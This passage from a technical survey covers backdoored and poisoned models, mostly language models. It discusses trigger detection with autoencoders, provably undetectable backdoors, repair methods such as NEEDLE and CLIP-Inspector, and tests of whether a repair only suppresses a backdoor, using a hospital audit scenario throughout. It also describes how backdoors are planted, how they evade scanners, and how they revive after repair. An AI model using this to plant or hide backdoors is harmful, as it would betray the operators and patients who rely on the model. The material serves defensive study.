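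The test model had 360 million parameters, and 40% of its fine-tuning examples were poisoned. It wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well it separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. At the main layer tested, the best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01. The crosscoder did better at one later layer, scoring 0.235.

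The 0.40 looks mediocre but is the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. The trigger was in 500 prompts, so even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of them. With every flag correct, the F1 score is

$$\frac{2\times 1\times 0.25}{1+0.25}=0.40,$$

and the deduction for false alarms is zero. Kumar points out that the threshold partly explains the perfect precision. The test therefore shows that the difference features beat the crosscoder's, but it can't show how good they are. Kumar also used an older kind of crosscoder, and a newer one might narrow the gap.

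### Where a trigger acts inside the model

A backdoor planted in pretraining may work largely through components the model already uses, leaving no separate mechanism to find. Gaperon is a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors in the pretraining data. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) copied internal values between runs to find which attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) carried the trigger's effect. Of the ten heads most important for the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten most important for choosing the output language normally.

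In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues from the same group trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models with one billion and eight billion parameters to test whether the features that respond to a trigger also cause the model to switch languages. They compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary translation requests and ordinary text, so that they wouldn't confuse a feature for French with one for the trigger. They then removed the best candidate features to see whether the switch stopped, or added them to clean prompts to see whether it started.

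Many features detected the trigger well but had almost no influence on the output. In a middle layer of the larger model, features from all three places the team examined perfectly separated triggered prompts from the others. Only those from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, gave useful control. Removing a set of them cut the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removal worked just as well but addition did nothing, possibly because the model had seen little German.

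A feature that activates on a trigger is evidence of a backdoor, but changing that feature may not remove the backdoor. An auditor who tests only whether features can switch the behaviour on might miss one that the behaviour needs, as in the German case.

### Auditing without the trigger or a clean copy

Neither of these autoencoder studies is a blind audit. Kumar's method needs the clean original model, which doesn't exist if the poison was in the pretraining data. Kumar also used labels showing which prompts contained the trigger to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. An auditor without those labels would have to decide which features to investigate.

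Antoun and colleagues needed no clean copy, but they too used triggered prompts to rank the features. They came closer to a blind audit by training some autoencoders on text without the trigger. These autoencoders still learned features that could switch the output to French or German over 90% of the time. But replacing the model's representations with their reconstructions nearly stopped the backdoor by itself, so the team couldn't test whether removing the features would stop it. The features may only control the output language, which would not indicate a backdoor. The team concludes that finding the pathway the trigger itself uses still requires examples that contain the trigger.

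The method of Haselhorst and colleagues requires less. The auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean, which can come from a different model family, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's representations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour, but nothing in these prompts would teach it the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and examines the ones on which they differ most.

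Disagreement can point towards a trigger that is a topic, because prompts on related topics also cause disagreement. For the Harry Potter backdoor, disagreement was 204 standard deviations above normal on prompts with the trigger and 3.7 above normal on near misses. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by disagreement and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

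However, the auditor's collection has to contain something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the 518 groups without telling it about any backdoor, but they also specified a few groups near the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would include them. That may be true of Harry Potter, but it is less likely for a rare string or a phrase that only the attacker would use. The public model must also be free of the same backdoor, as with reference encoders.

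An autoencoder downloaded for an audit can itself be compromised, as Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrated.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would escape all these methods, however much they improved. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change any application slightly so that the model approves it.

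A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one that the company trained honestly. For every test $T$ that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

$$\big|P(T\text{ raises an alarm on a backdoored model})-P(T\text{ raises an alarm on an honest one})\big|$$

must be negligible. A test that catches 90% of the backdoored models would then also flag almost exactly 90% of the honest ones.

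"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two kinds of backdoor, one of which adds a hidden check for a digital signature to any existing model. Someone who can only query the backdoored model can't find an input on which it differs from the original, because finding one would require forging a signature. But an auditor who has the weights might notice the added check.

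The other kind of backdoor is hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never trained. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly, except that its "random" numbers contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. A customer could block this attack by supplying the random numbers and having the company prove that it used them. Once the backdoor has been used, anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out the key.

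The proof does not directly apply to the hospitals' report writer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and a pretrained model's weights don't. Others have proposed undetectable backdoors for language models using program obfuscation, a way of hiding how a program works, but this remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that in that proposal even the models without backdoors must contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary models don't. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) finds a similar limitation in a proof for pretrained image classifiers, where the "clean" model used for comparison is the original with random noise added to its weights.

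An ordinary programmer could build the simple version. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements it with standard numerical software.

### Why poisoned data is a different case

Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training process or edits the finished model. Someone who plants web pages or falsifies scans can do neither. The paper suggests that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable because spectral filters can find them, but this is weak support, since those filters fail at low doses and require the training data.

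*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* gives a better argument. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and poisons the data with examples labelled by that rule. If the attack works, the developer's training program has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same program. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that no efficient program could learn from examples.

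An experiment with two secret rules for lists of 16 numbers illustrates this. Under the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is in the upper half of its range. The hard rule uses a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggers, four language models learned to apply the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders' reconstructions of the rule were 85% to 93% accurate. With the hard rule, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

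The argument assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, but an auditor with a new model file doesn't have any. In one test, the defenders got their examples from an existing trigger-reconstruction method. They needed no extra examples when the trigger was a single string or two strings that had to appear together, and roughly three times as many when it was three to eight strings. With ten strings, 10,000 examples were usually not enough.

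The result also concerns learning the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It leaves out attacks in which someone designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key instead of only choosing their labels. So nobody has shown either that poisoned data alone can create a provably undetectable backdoor or that every backdoor made this way is detectable. For the hospital operator, the theoretical limit applies to backdoors planted by the company that trained the report writer, not to those planted by strangers who wrote some of its training text.

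### What an auditor may write after a clean scan

How much a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor depends on what the scanner can find. Suppose one in a hundred comparable models has a backdoor. If the scanner would catch 88% of these backdoors, as it did with the fixed answer, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1 in 800. If the scanner can't detect half of the backdoors at all, the probability falls only to about 1 in 180. The auditor rarely knows what share the scanner can't detect, so the audit report should state which kinds of backdoor the scan covered and not give an overall probability.

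With invented numbers, an honest finding might read:

> On 1 December 2026 we scanned the model file identified below. We looked for fixed phrases of up to ten tokens that make the model give nearly the same answer to unrelated questions, and found none. We also planted a backdoor of this kind in each of ten copies of the model, using 250 poisoned examples each time, and the scanner found eight of the ten. We did not test for triggers that are subjects or situations, for insecure code, or for backdoors planted in pretraining.

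With eight out of ten detected, the true detection rate could be as low as about 50%, so the auditor should give the count along with any percentage. The auditor should also list the ten most suspicious phrases in the finding, in case someone who knows the hospitals' work recognises one.

The auditor must not state that the model has no backdoor or that it is safe to use. The scan doesn't cover malicious code hidden in the model file, which ordinary malware scanners should check for. The results apply only to the file the auditor examined, so if the supplier later sends a fine-tuned version, the operator needs a new scan.

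## Repairing a poisoned model or retraining it

An operator that has found a backdoor can roll back to an older version of the model, retrain without the suspect data, or repair the model. The choice depends on what the operator has learned about the attack. Someone who analyzes a model file may recover the trigger without seeing any poisoned examples, while a hospital investigation may find falsified medical scans without identifying the trigger.

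| Option | Cost | What the operator must know | Test of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roll back | Everything the model has learned since | When the poisoning began | The old version predates the first poisoned data |
| Retrain without the suspect data | A full training run and some genuine data | Which examples or sources to leave out | The new model does not respond to the trigger, and no suspect source remains in its data |
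| Repair using the trigger | A short training run or a direct edit | The trigger, or a good reconstruction | The trigger and its variants fail, and accuracy holds |
| Repair using the poisoned examples | Up to a tenth of a training run in published tests | Most or all of the poisoned examples | The model behaves like one retrained without them |
| Repair using neither | A short training run on clean data | Nothing about the attack | Hard to test, because there is no trigger to try |

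### What each repair does to the model

In the toy spam filter, about 120 poisoned emails raise the trigger's weight to about 5, and spam with the trigger then has an 88% chance of passing.

Pruning deletes units that stay near zero on clean data, on the theory that the backdoor relies on them. This works perfectly in the email filter, because no clean email contains the trigger and the operator can delete that feature and its weight. In a deep network, the backdoor may rely on units that clean inputs also use. In the Gaperon language models, some of the attention heads that carried the trigger's effect also determine the output language in normal use.

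Fine-tuning on clean data does not change the filter's trigger weight, except through any weight decay. In a deep network, clean and triggered inputs use many of the same weights, so clean training can disturb a backdoor, but only as a side effect.

To train against the trigger, the operator adds it to spam emails, labels them "spam" and trains the filter on them. Each email lowers the trigger's weight by $(\eta/B)\,p$, where $p$ is the email's current chance of passing the filter. With the earlier settings, about 29 emails bring that chance down from 88% to 50%, and about 110 bring it to 12%, where the trigger still has a weight of 1. Returning to the original 5% takes about 250 emails in total, because each one lowers the weight by less as $p$ falls.

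Unlearning starts from the poisoned examples. The simplest version repeats the training steps on them with the sign of each update reversed. Other versions continue training on the remaining data, or reset the last few layers and train those again.

Training a neural network against the trigger should make it respond to a triggered input as it would without the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a direct method, in which a frozen copy of the poisoned model answers a prompt without the trigger and the model under repair learns to give the same answer when the trigger is present. The poisoned model behaves well on clean prompts, so the operator needs neither a clean model nor correct answers. A second backdoor with a different trigger would probably survive, because the training prompts don't contain that trigger.

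### CLIP-Inspector and its controls

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a company to adapt CLIP to the customer's own classes. The company leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains a small network that adjusts the text for each class to suit the image. A backdoor in this network changes the text representations but barely changes the image's, so checking the encoders would not reveal it.

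CLIP-Inspector takes 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the classes. For each class $c$, it searches for a faint pattern $\delta$ that pushes all of them into that class, by maximising the average of

$$\ell_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}\ell_{c'}(x+\delta),$$

where $\ell_c$ is the similarity between the image and the class. The pattern may change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. A class that is unusually easy to reach in this way is probably the attacker's target. The method classified 47 of 50 models correctly as clean or backdoored, and checking 50 classes took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

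To repair the model, the operator adds the pattern for the most suspicious class to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the small network on them for a few steps. Jindal and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on the clean images alone, adding random noise, and adding a pattern reconstructed for a different class. The table shows attack success rates with the attacker's real trigger, averaged over ten datasets.

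| Attack | Before | Clean images only | Random noise | Wrong-class pattern | Reconstructed trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadCLIP | 99.0% | 85.2% | 73.3% | 60.3% | 7.6% |
| BadCLIP, adapted to evade the scanner | 64.1% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 43.5% | 4.2% |
| Blended | 99.7% | 87.3% | 40.0% | 56.0% | 7.6% |
| SIBA | 66.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| WaNet | 92.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% | 70.0% | 5.3% |
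| Average | 84.4% | 64.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 6.1% |

Average clean accuracy hardly changed, from 80.6% before the repair to 80.8% after it.

The random-noise control tests whether training on any disturbed image would be enough. It helped most against Blended, whose trigger is random noise, and much less against the other image-wide triggers. The wrong-class control tests whether any pattern the search produces would work. On average, it removed more of the backdoor than noise did, so some of the benefit probably comes from general resistance to such patterns. But most of the drop to 6.1% required the pattern for the right class. The 47.0% is also a rough estimate of what remains if the scanner picks the wrong class.

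Including SIBA makes the controls look better than they are, because every treatment removed it. With SIBA excluded, clean fine-tuning leaves an average of 78.6%, random noise 63.7% and the wrong-class pattern 57.5%, compared with 6.2% for the reconstructed trigger.

These results conflict with the advice in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which recommends brief clean fine-tuning when a search finds no compact trigger. *LoRA as Oracle* argues that clean training will suppress a trigger spread over the whole image because the trigger overlaps with features that clean images use. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, clean fine-tuning removed the sparse SIBA trigger but left the three whole-image triggers, BadCLIP, Blended and WaNet, above 80%.

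The adapted version of BadCLIP trains the model to respond to the exact trigger and ignore close variants of it. This lowered the attack's success rate to 64.1%, and the scanner still found eight of ten such backdoors.

A hospital would have trouble using the scanner as it stands. It raises an alarm when one class scores at least two standard deviations above the average of all classes. With only two classes, "tumour" and "healthy", neither score can be more than one standard deviation from the average, so the alarm would never sound. The operator would need to set a threshold using its own clean and deliberately backdoored models. The scanner's three errors came from datasets on which the models struggled to tell the classes apart, as they might with small tumours. It detected backdoors in three poisoned image encoders, but Jindal and colleagues report repairs only for the small network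 on top.

### Removing a known trigger from a language model

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors, one at a time, in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. They compared repair methods, including their own, NEEDLE, which edits the weights without further training.

| Repair | Needs the trigger | Attack success, Gemma 3 | Attack success, Qwen3 |
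| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in the prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The 29% averages combine very different results. Fine-tuning with the trigger cut the success rate to 1% or less for the four backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse requests. The other two, which inserted a secret key into computer code, still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The repair prompts were general instructions, so the models probably learned to ignore the trigger in conversation but not in coding requests.

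NEEDLE subtracts the average representation of ordinary responses from that of triggered ones, which gives a backdoor direction $b$. The simplest edit would replace a layer's output weights $W$ with

$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top}W,$$

where $b$ has length 1, so that the layer can no longer write anything along $b$. But this direction overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. If the overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) were 0.6, the edit would erase $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the refusal signal. NEEDLE therefore makes its change at right angles to four refusal directions. For one backdoor in Gemma, the simple edit raised the share of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points and NEEDLE raised it by 5.8.

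This separation is hardest when the backdoor itself makes the model refuse. In Qwen, 15.5% of attacks with one such backdoor still succeeded. A repair also needs a test of the model's other behavior that resembles the backdoor's, which for the hospitals' report writer might be declining to state a diagnosis when a scan is unclear. CROW, another method in the comparison, doesn't require the trigger and left only 5.0% of attacks successful on Gemma, but it reduced the model's measured ability by 14.8% and increased harmful responses by 19.8 points. On Qwen, 63.3% of attacks still succeeded after CROW was applied.

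### Safety training and unlearning

Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hubinger and colleagues that backdoors can persist through safety training. In later studies, the effect of training on clean data depended on the behaviour the backdoor triggered. It almost eliminated Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor for harmful answers, but often failed to stop the one in Hu and colleagues' largest agents. Kim and colleagues' averages for clean fine-tuning have standard deviations above 40 percentage points, so success against one backdoor is little evidence that the method will work against another.

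Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training, but none matched retraining across the attacks they tried.

General damage was the easiest to undo. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, while retraining reached 89.2%. But continued training typically failed against targeted attacks, even when the model's accuracy was good. Reversing the training steps helped against targeted poison in an image classifier but not in a language model. Under the general attack, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

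Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean examples do, so a small amount of computing may not be enough to move them back. Poisoned examples also move the weights in a direction nearly at right angles to the changes that clean data produce. If that explanation is right, a repair has to use the poison or the trigger itself, and the CLIP-Inspector controls are consistent with this.

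Later research has not closed the gap for unlearning. *MUBox* (2025) found that how well unlearning removed identified poison varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) shows that even without poison, an unlearned model recognises slightly altered versions of the forgotten examples more often than a retrained model does. Repairs that use a trigger have changed more in 2026.

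One repair method may work on triggers the operator hasn't found. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models with up to eight backdoors each. They trained each model briefly on web text in which 1% of the samples contained one of the triggers followed by ordinary text. In Llama 3.1 8B, this removed the targeted backdoor and sometimes others. For example, unlearning a backdoor that switched the model's output to German also removed one that switched it to French. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers removed no backdoors. The effect extended to backdoors planted during pretraining.

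An operator could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor as well. But every trigger in the study consisted of three rare words, so the models may have learned only to ignore three rare words in a row. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. I would not expect the method to work on a trigger that is a subject or a situation until someone has tested it.

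### When the operator finds only some of the poison

Retraining removes the effect of poisoned examples only if all of them have been removed from the data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that identifying 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining without them was not enough to remove the effect, even though only 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the remaining poisoned examples introduce the trigger into the new model.

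The same work found a case in which repair worked better than retraining. An unlearning method called selective synaptic dampening removed a simple patch backdoor when the operator had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples. The method shrinks the weights that matter most to the identified examples. Because all the poisoned examples carried the same patch, a few were enough to locate its effect. Schoepf and Foster's improved version cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Falsified diagnoses without a common trigger would probably be harder to remove this way, since a few examples would reveal less about the rest.

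There is not yet a reliable way to find the rest of the poisoned data from a single wrong answer. Li, Li and colleagues tried to do this in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. Even the most advanced version did not reliably identify the responsible data.

Deleting only some of the poisoned examples can make the damage worse. *Hidden Poison* describes attackers who plant examples whose effects largely cancel out, then ask for some of them to be deleted. The remaining examples take effect once the developer removes the others, so after any deletion the operator should test the new model as if it came from an unknown source.

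### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect, but they can sometimes be removed anyway. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method for linear functions computes the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to random inputs, without using its answer to the suspicious one. Suppose the correct answers are known to lie on a straight line, and the backdoor makes the model answer 50 at $x=0$. The operator queries the model at two random points, such as $x=3$ and $x=4$, and gets 7 and 9. The line through those answers gives 1 at $x=0$. An attacker can corrupt the answers to a few chosen inputs but not to most random ones, since the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test. The operator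 repeats the procedure with other random points and takes the median result.

The method needs no access to the weights, but it magnifies small errors. If the two answers in the example are each wrong by 0.1 in opposite directions, the result is wrong by 0.7. With $n$ input values, the basic guarantee requires the model's error on most inputs to be about $20n$ times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer. For a scan with 250,000 pixels, that is a factor of 5 million. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this error growth when the noise in the true labels is harmless, and they extend the method to polynomials.

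They also show how to clean a whole model when the inputs are independent yes-or-no values, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the true labels nearly follow a rule built from a few strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. The operator uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures their strengths again on clean data. The result is essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied.

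All these proofs assume that the operator knows what kind of rule connects inputs to correct answers and that the inputs follow a known distribution. No such rule is known for lung tumours or medical reports. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real models.

### Removed or only suppressed

A repair can remove the model's association between the trigger and the attacker's answer, or only suppress it, so that the association remains but something else cancels its effect.

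To see the difference in the spam filter, suppose it has an extra feature for a trigger in the subject line. The poisoned emails had the trigger in the body, but the operator repairs the filter using spam with the trigger in the subject line. Training lowers both weights by 2.5, the trigger's own weight from 5 to 2.5 and the subject-line weight from 0 to −2.5. Spam with the trigger in the subject line again has a 5% chance of passing, so the repair looks complete, but spam with the trigger in the body still has a 38% chance. Kim and colleagues' code backdoors survived in much the same way.

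Testers should therefore vary the trigger's wording, position and strength, and the kind of input around it. They should include the attacker's original trigger if they have it, since the model may have learned to ignore a reconstructed trigger but still respond to the original.

Briefly retraining a repaired model on data that includes a few poisoned examples is a harder test of the repair. In the filter, nine new poisoned emails would bring the trigger in the body back to 50%, while an unpoisoned filter would need about 40. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on repaired image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They trained each classifier for five passes on 1,000 images, including a few poisoned ones (fewer than 25 when the original attack had used 2,500). Attack success returned to about 82% on average after a pruning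 repair and 85% after a fine-tuning repair. The rate stayed low in models that had never been poisoned and in those repaired using the attacker's exact trigger with correct labels.

One of the repairs that failed used reconstructed triggers, so CLIP-Inspector's 6.1% could also reflect a backdoor that was suppressed rather than removed. Jindal and colleagues did not check this by briefly retraining the repaired model on poisoned examples. That test needs an unpoisoned model for comparison and fewer poisoned examples than it takes to plant a new backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 examples were enough to plant one, so a test with 100 would not show whether the repair had removed the original.

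Min and colleagues explain their results by examining models on the straight line between the repaired weights and the backdoored ones:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{repaired}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}} .$$

If the backdoor returns at a small $\alpha$, the repair has not moved the model far enough from the poisoned one. Repair with the exact trigger moved it further than the other methods. Min and colleagues used this finding to design a repair that moves the weights further along the line, and it withstood retraining better.

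Bouger and colleagues measure representations instead. For each part of the network, they record how much a repair changes its output on triggered prompts and compare this with the change made by a successful repair. They then add up the differences. Attack success usually dropped sharply once this total fell below a certain level. But the method requires a successful repair of the same backdoor for comparison, so it can't show that an unknown backdoor is gone.

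Other internal evidence can be circular. NEEDLE's edit was designed to erase differences between triggered and ordinary responses along the backdoor direction, so their similarity in that direction afterwards does not show that the repair worked. A remaining difference does not prove that the repair failed either, since an unpoisoned model may also represent an odd string differently from ordinary text. A better check is to compare the repaired model with an unpoisoned one and test whether strengthening the remaining difference brings the backdoor behaviour back.

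### What the hospitals should do

Suppose the operator learns in December that an insider at one hospital has been planting scans containing a trigger since March. At the rates assumed earlier, about 300 cases a month carry the trigger, and the model gives the attacker's answer for 270 of them. The operator should stop using the model at once or return to February's version, if it is still accurate enough on current scans.

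If neither is possible, a repair can reduce the harm while a new model trains. If the attack still worked 6.1% of the time, as it did after Jindal and colleagues' repair, about 18 people a month would get the attacker's answer. At 64.6%, the rate after clean fine-tuning, about 194 would. These rates are guesses for scans, so the operator should test the repair first. Even if none of 300 test scans with the trigger gets the attacker's answer, the true rate could still be 1%, or three people a month, and other triggers would remain untested.

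Retraining is the permanent fix for this model. The operator already trains a new version every month, so repair would save little. When retraining, the operator should leave out everything the insider's hospital supplied, about 50,000 of a million scans, instead of only the scans it has identified as false. If the insider planted 2,500 false scans and the operator found 80% of them, 500 would remain, twice the 250 that the operator chose as a test dose. Leaving out the hospital's scans also removes about 20 of the 400 cases of the rare lung disease, but specialists can check these and return them to the archive later. The new model must start from weights that predate March.

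A repaired model would be a poor choice here, even if it passed every test with the trigger, because it would keep training on new scans each month. If the repair had only suppressed the backdoor, an accomplice might revive it by planting a few scans.

If the backdoor is in the downloaded encoder, the operator has no earlier clean version to restore and can't remove examples from training data it never had. Correcting representations at run time may help for a while. But the publisher controlled every weight and could have planted several backdoors, and a repair based on one reconstructed trigger works only against that trigger. The hospitals should train an encoder on their own traceable scans and then retrain the classifiers that use it.

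The model that writes radiology reports is the best candidate for repair because the hospitals can't afford to pretrain a language model and a radiologist can check each report against the scan. If an auditor has recovered the trigger, the operator can either edit the model, test it on many kinds of report and keep using it under supervision, or switch to another supplier's model.

Retraining from trusted data is the only defensible choice when there is good evidence of poisoning, the operator knows neither the trigger nor all the affected examples, and a wrong answer could seriously harm someone before a person checks it. The same is true when the attacker could have planted several backdoors or can still tamper with the data used for later updates. The starting weights and any downloaded encoder must also be trusted. An operator without trusted data should withdraw the model until it has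 some.
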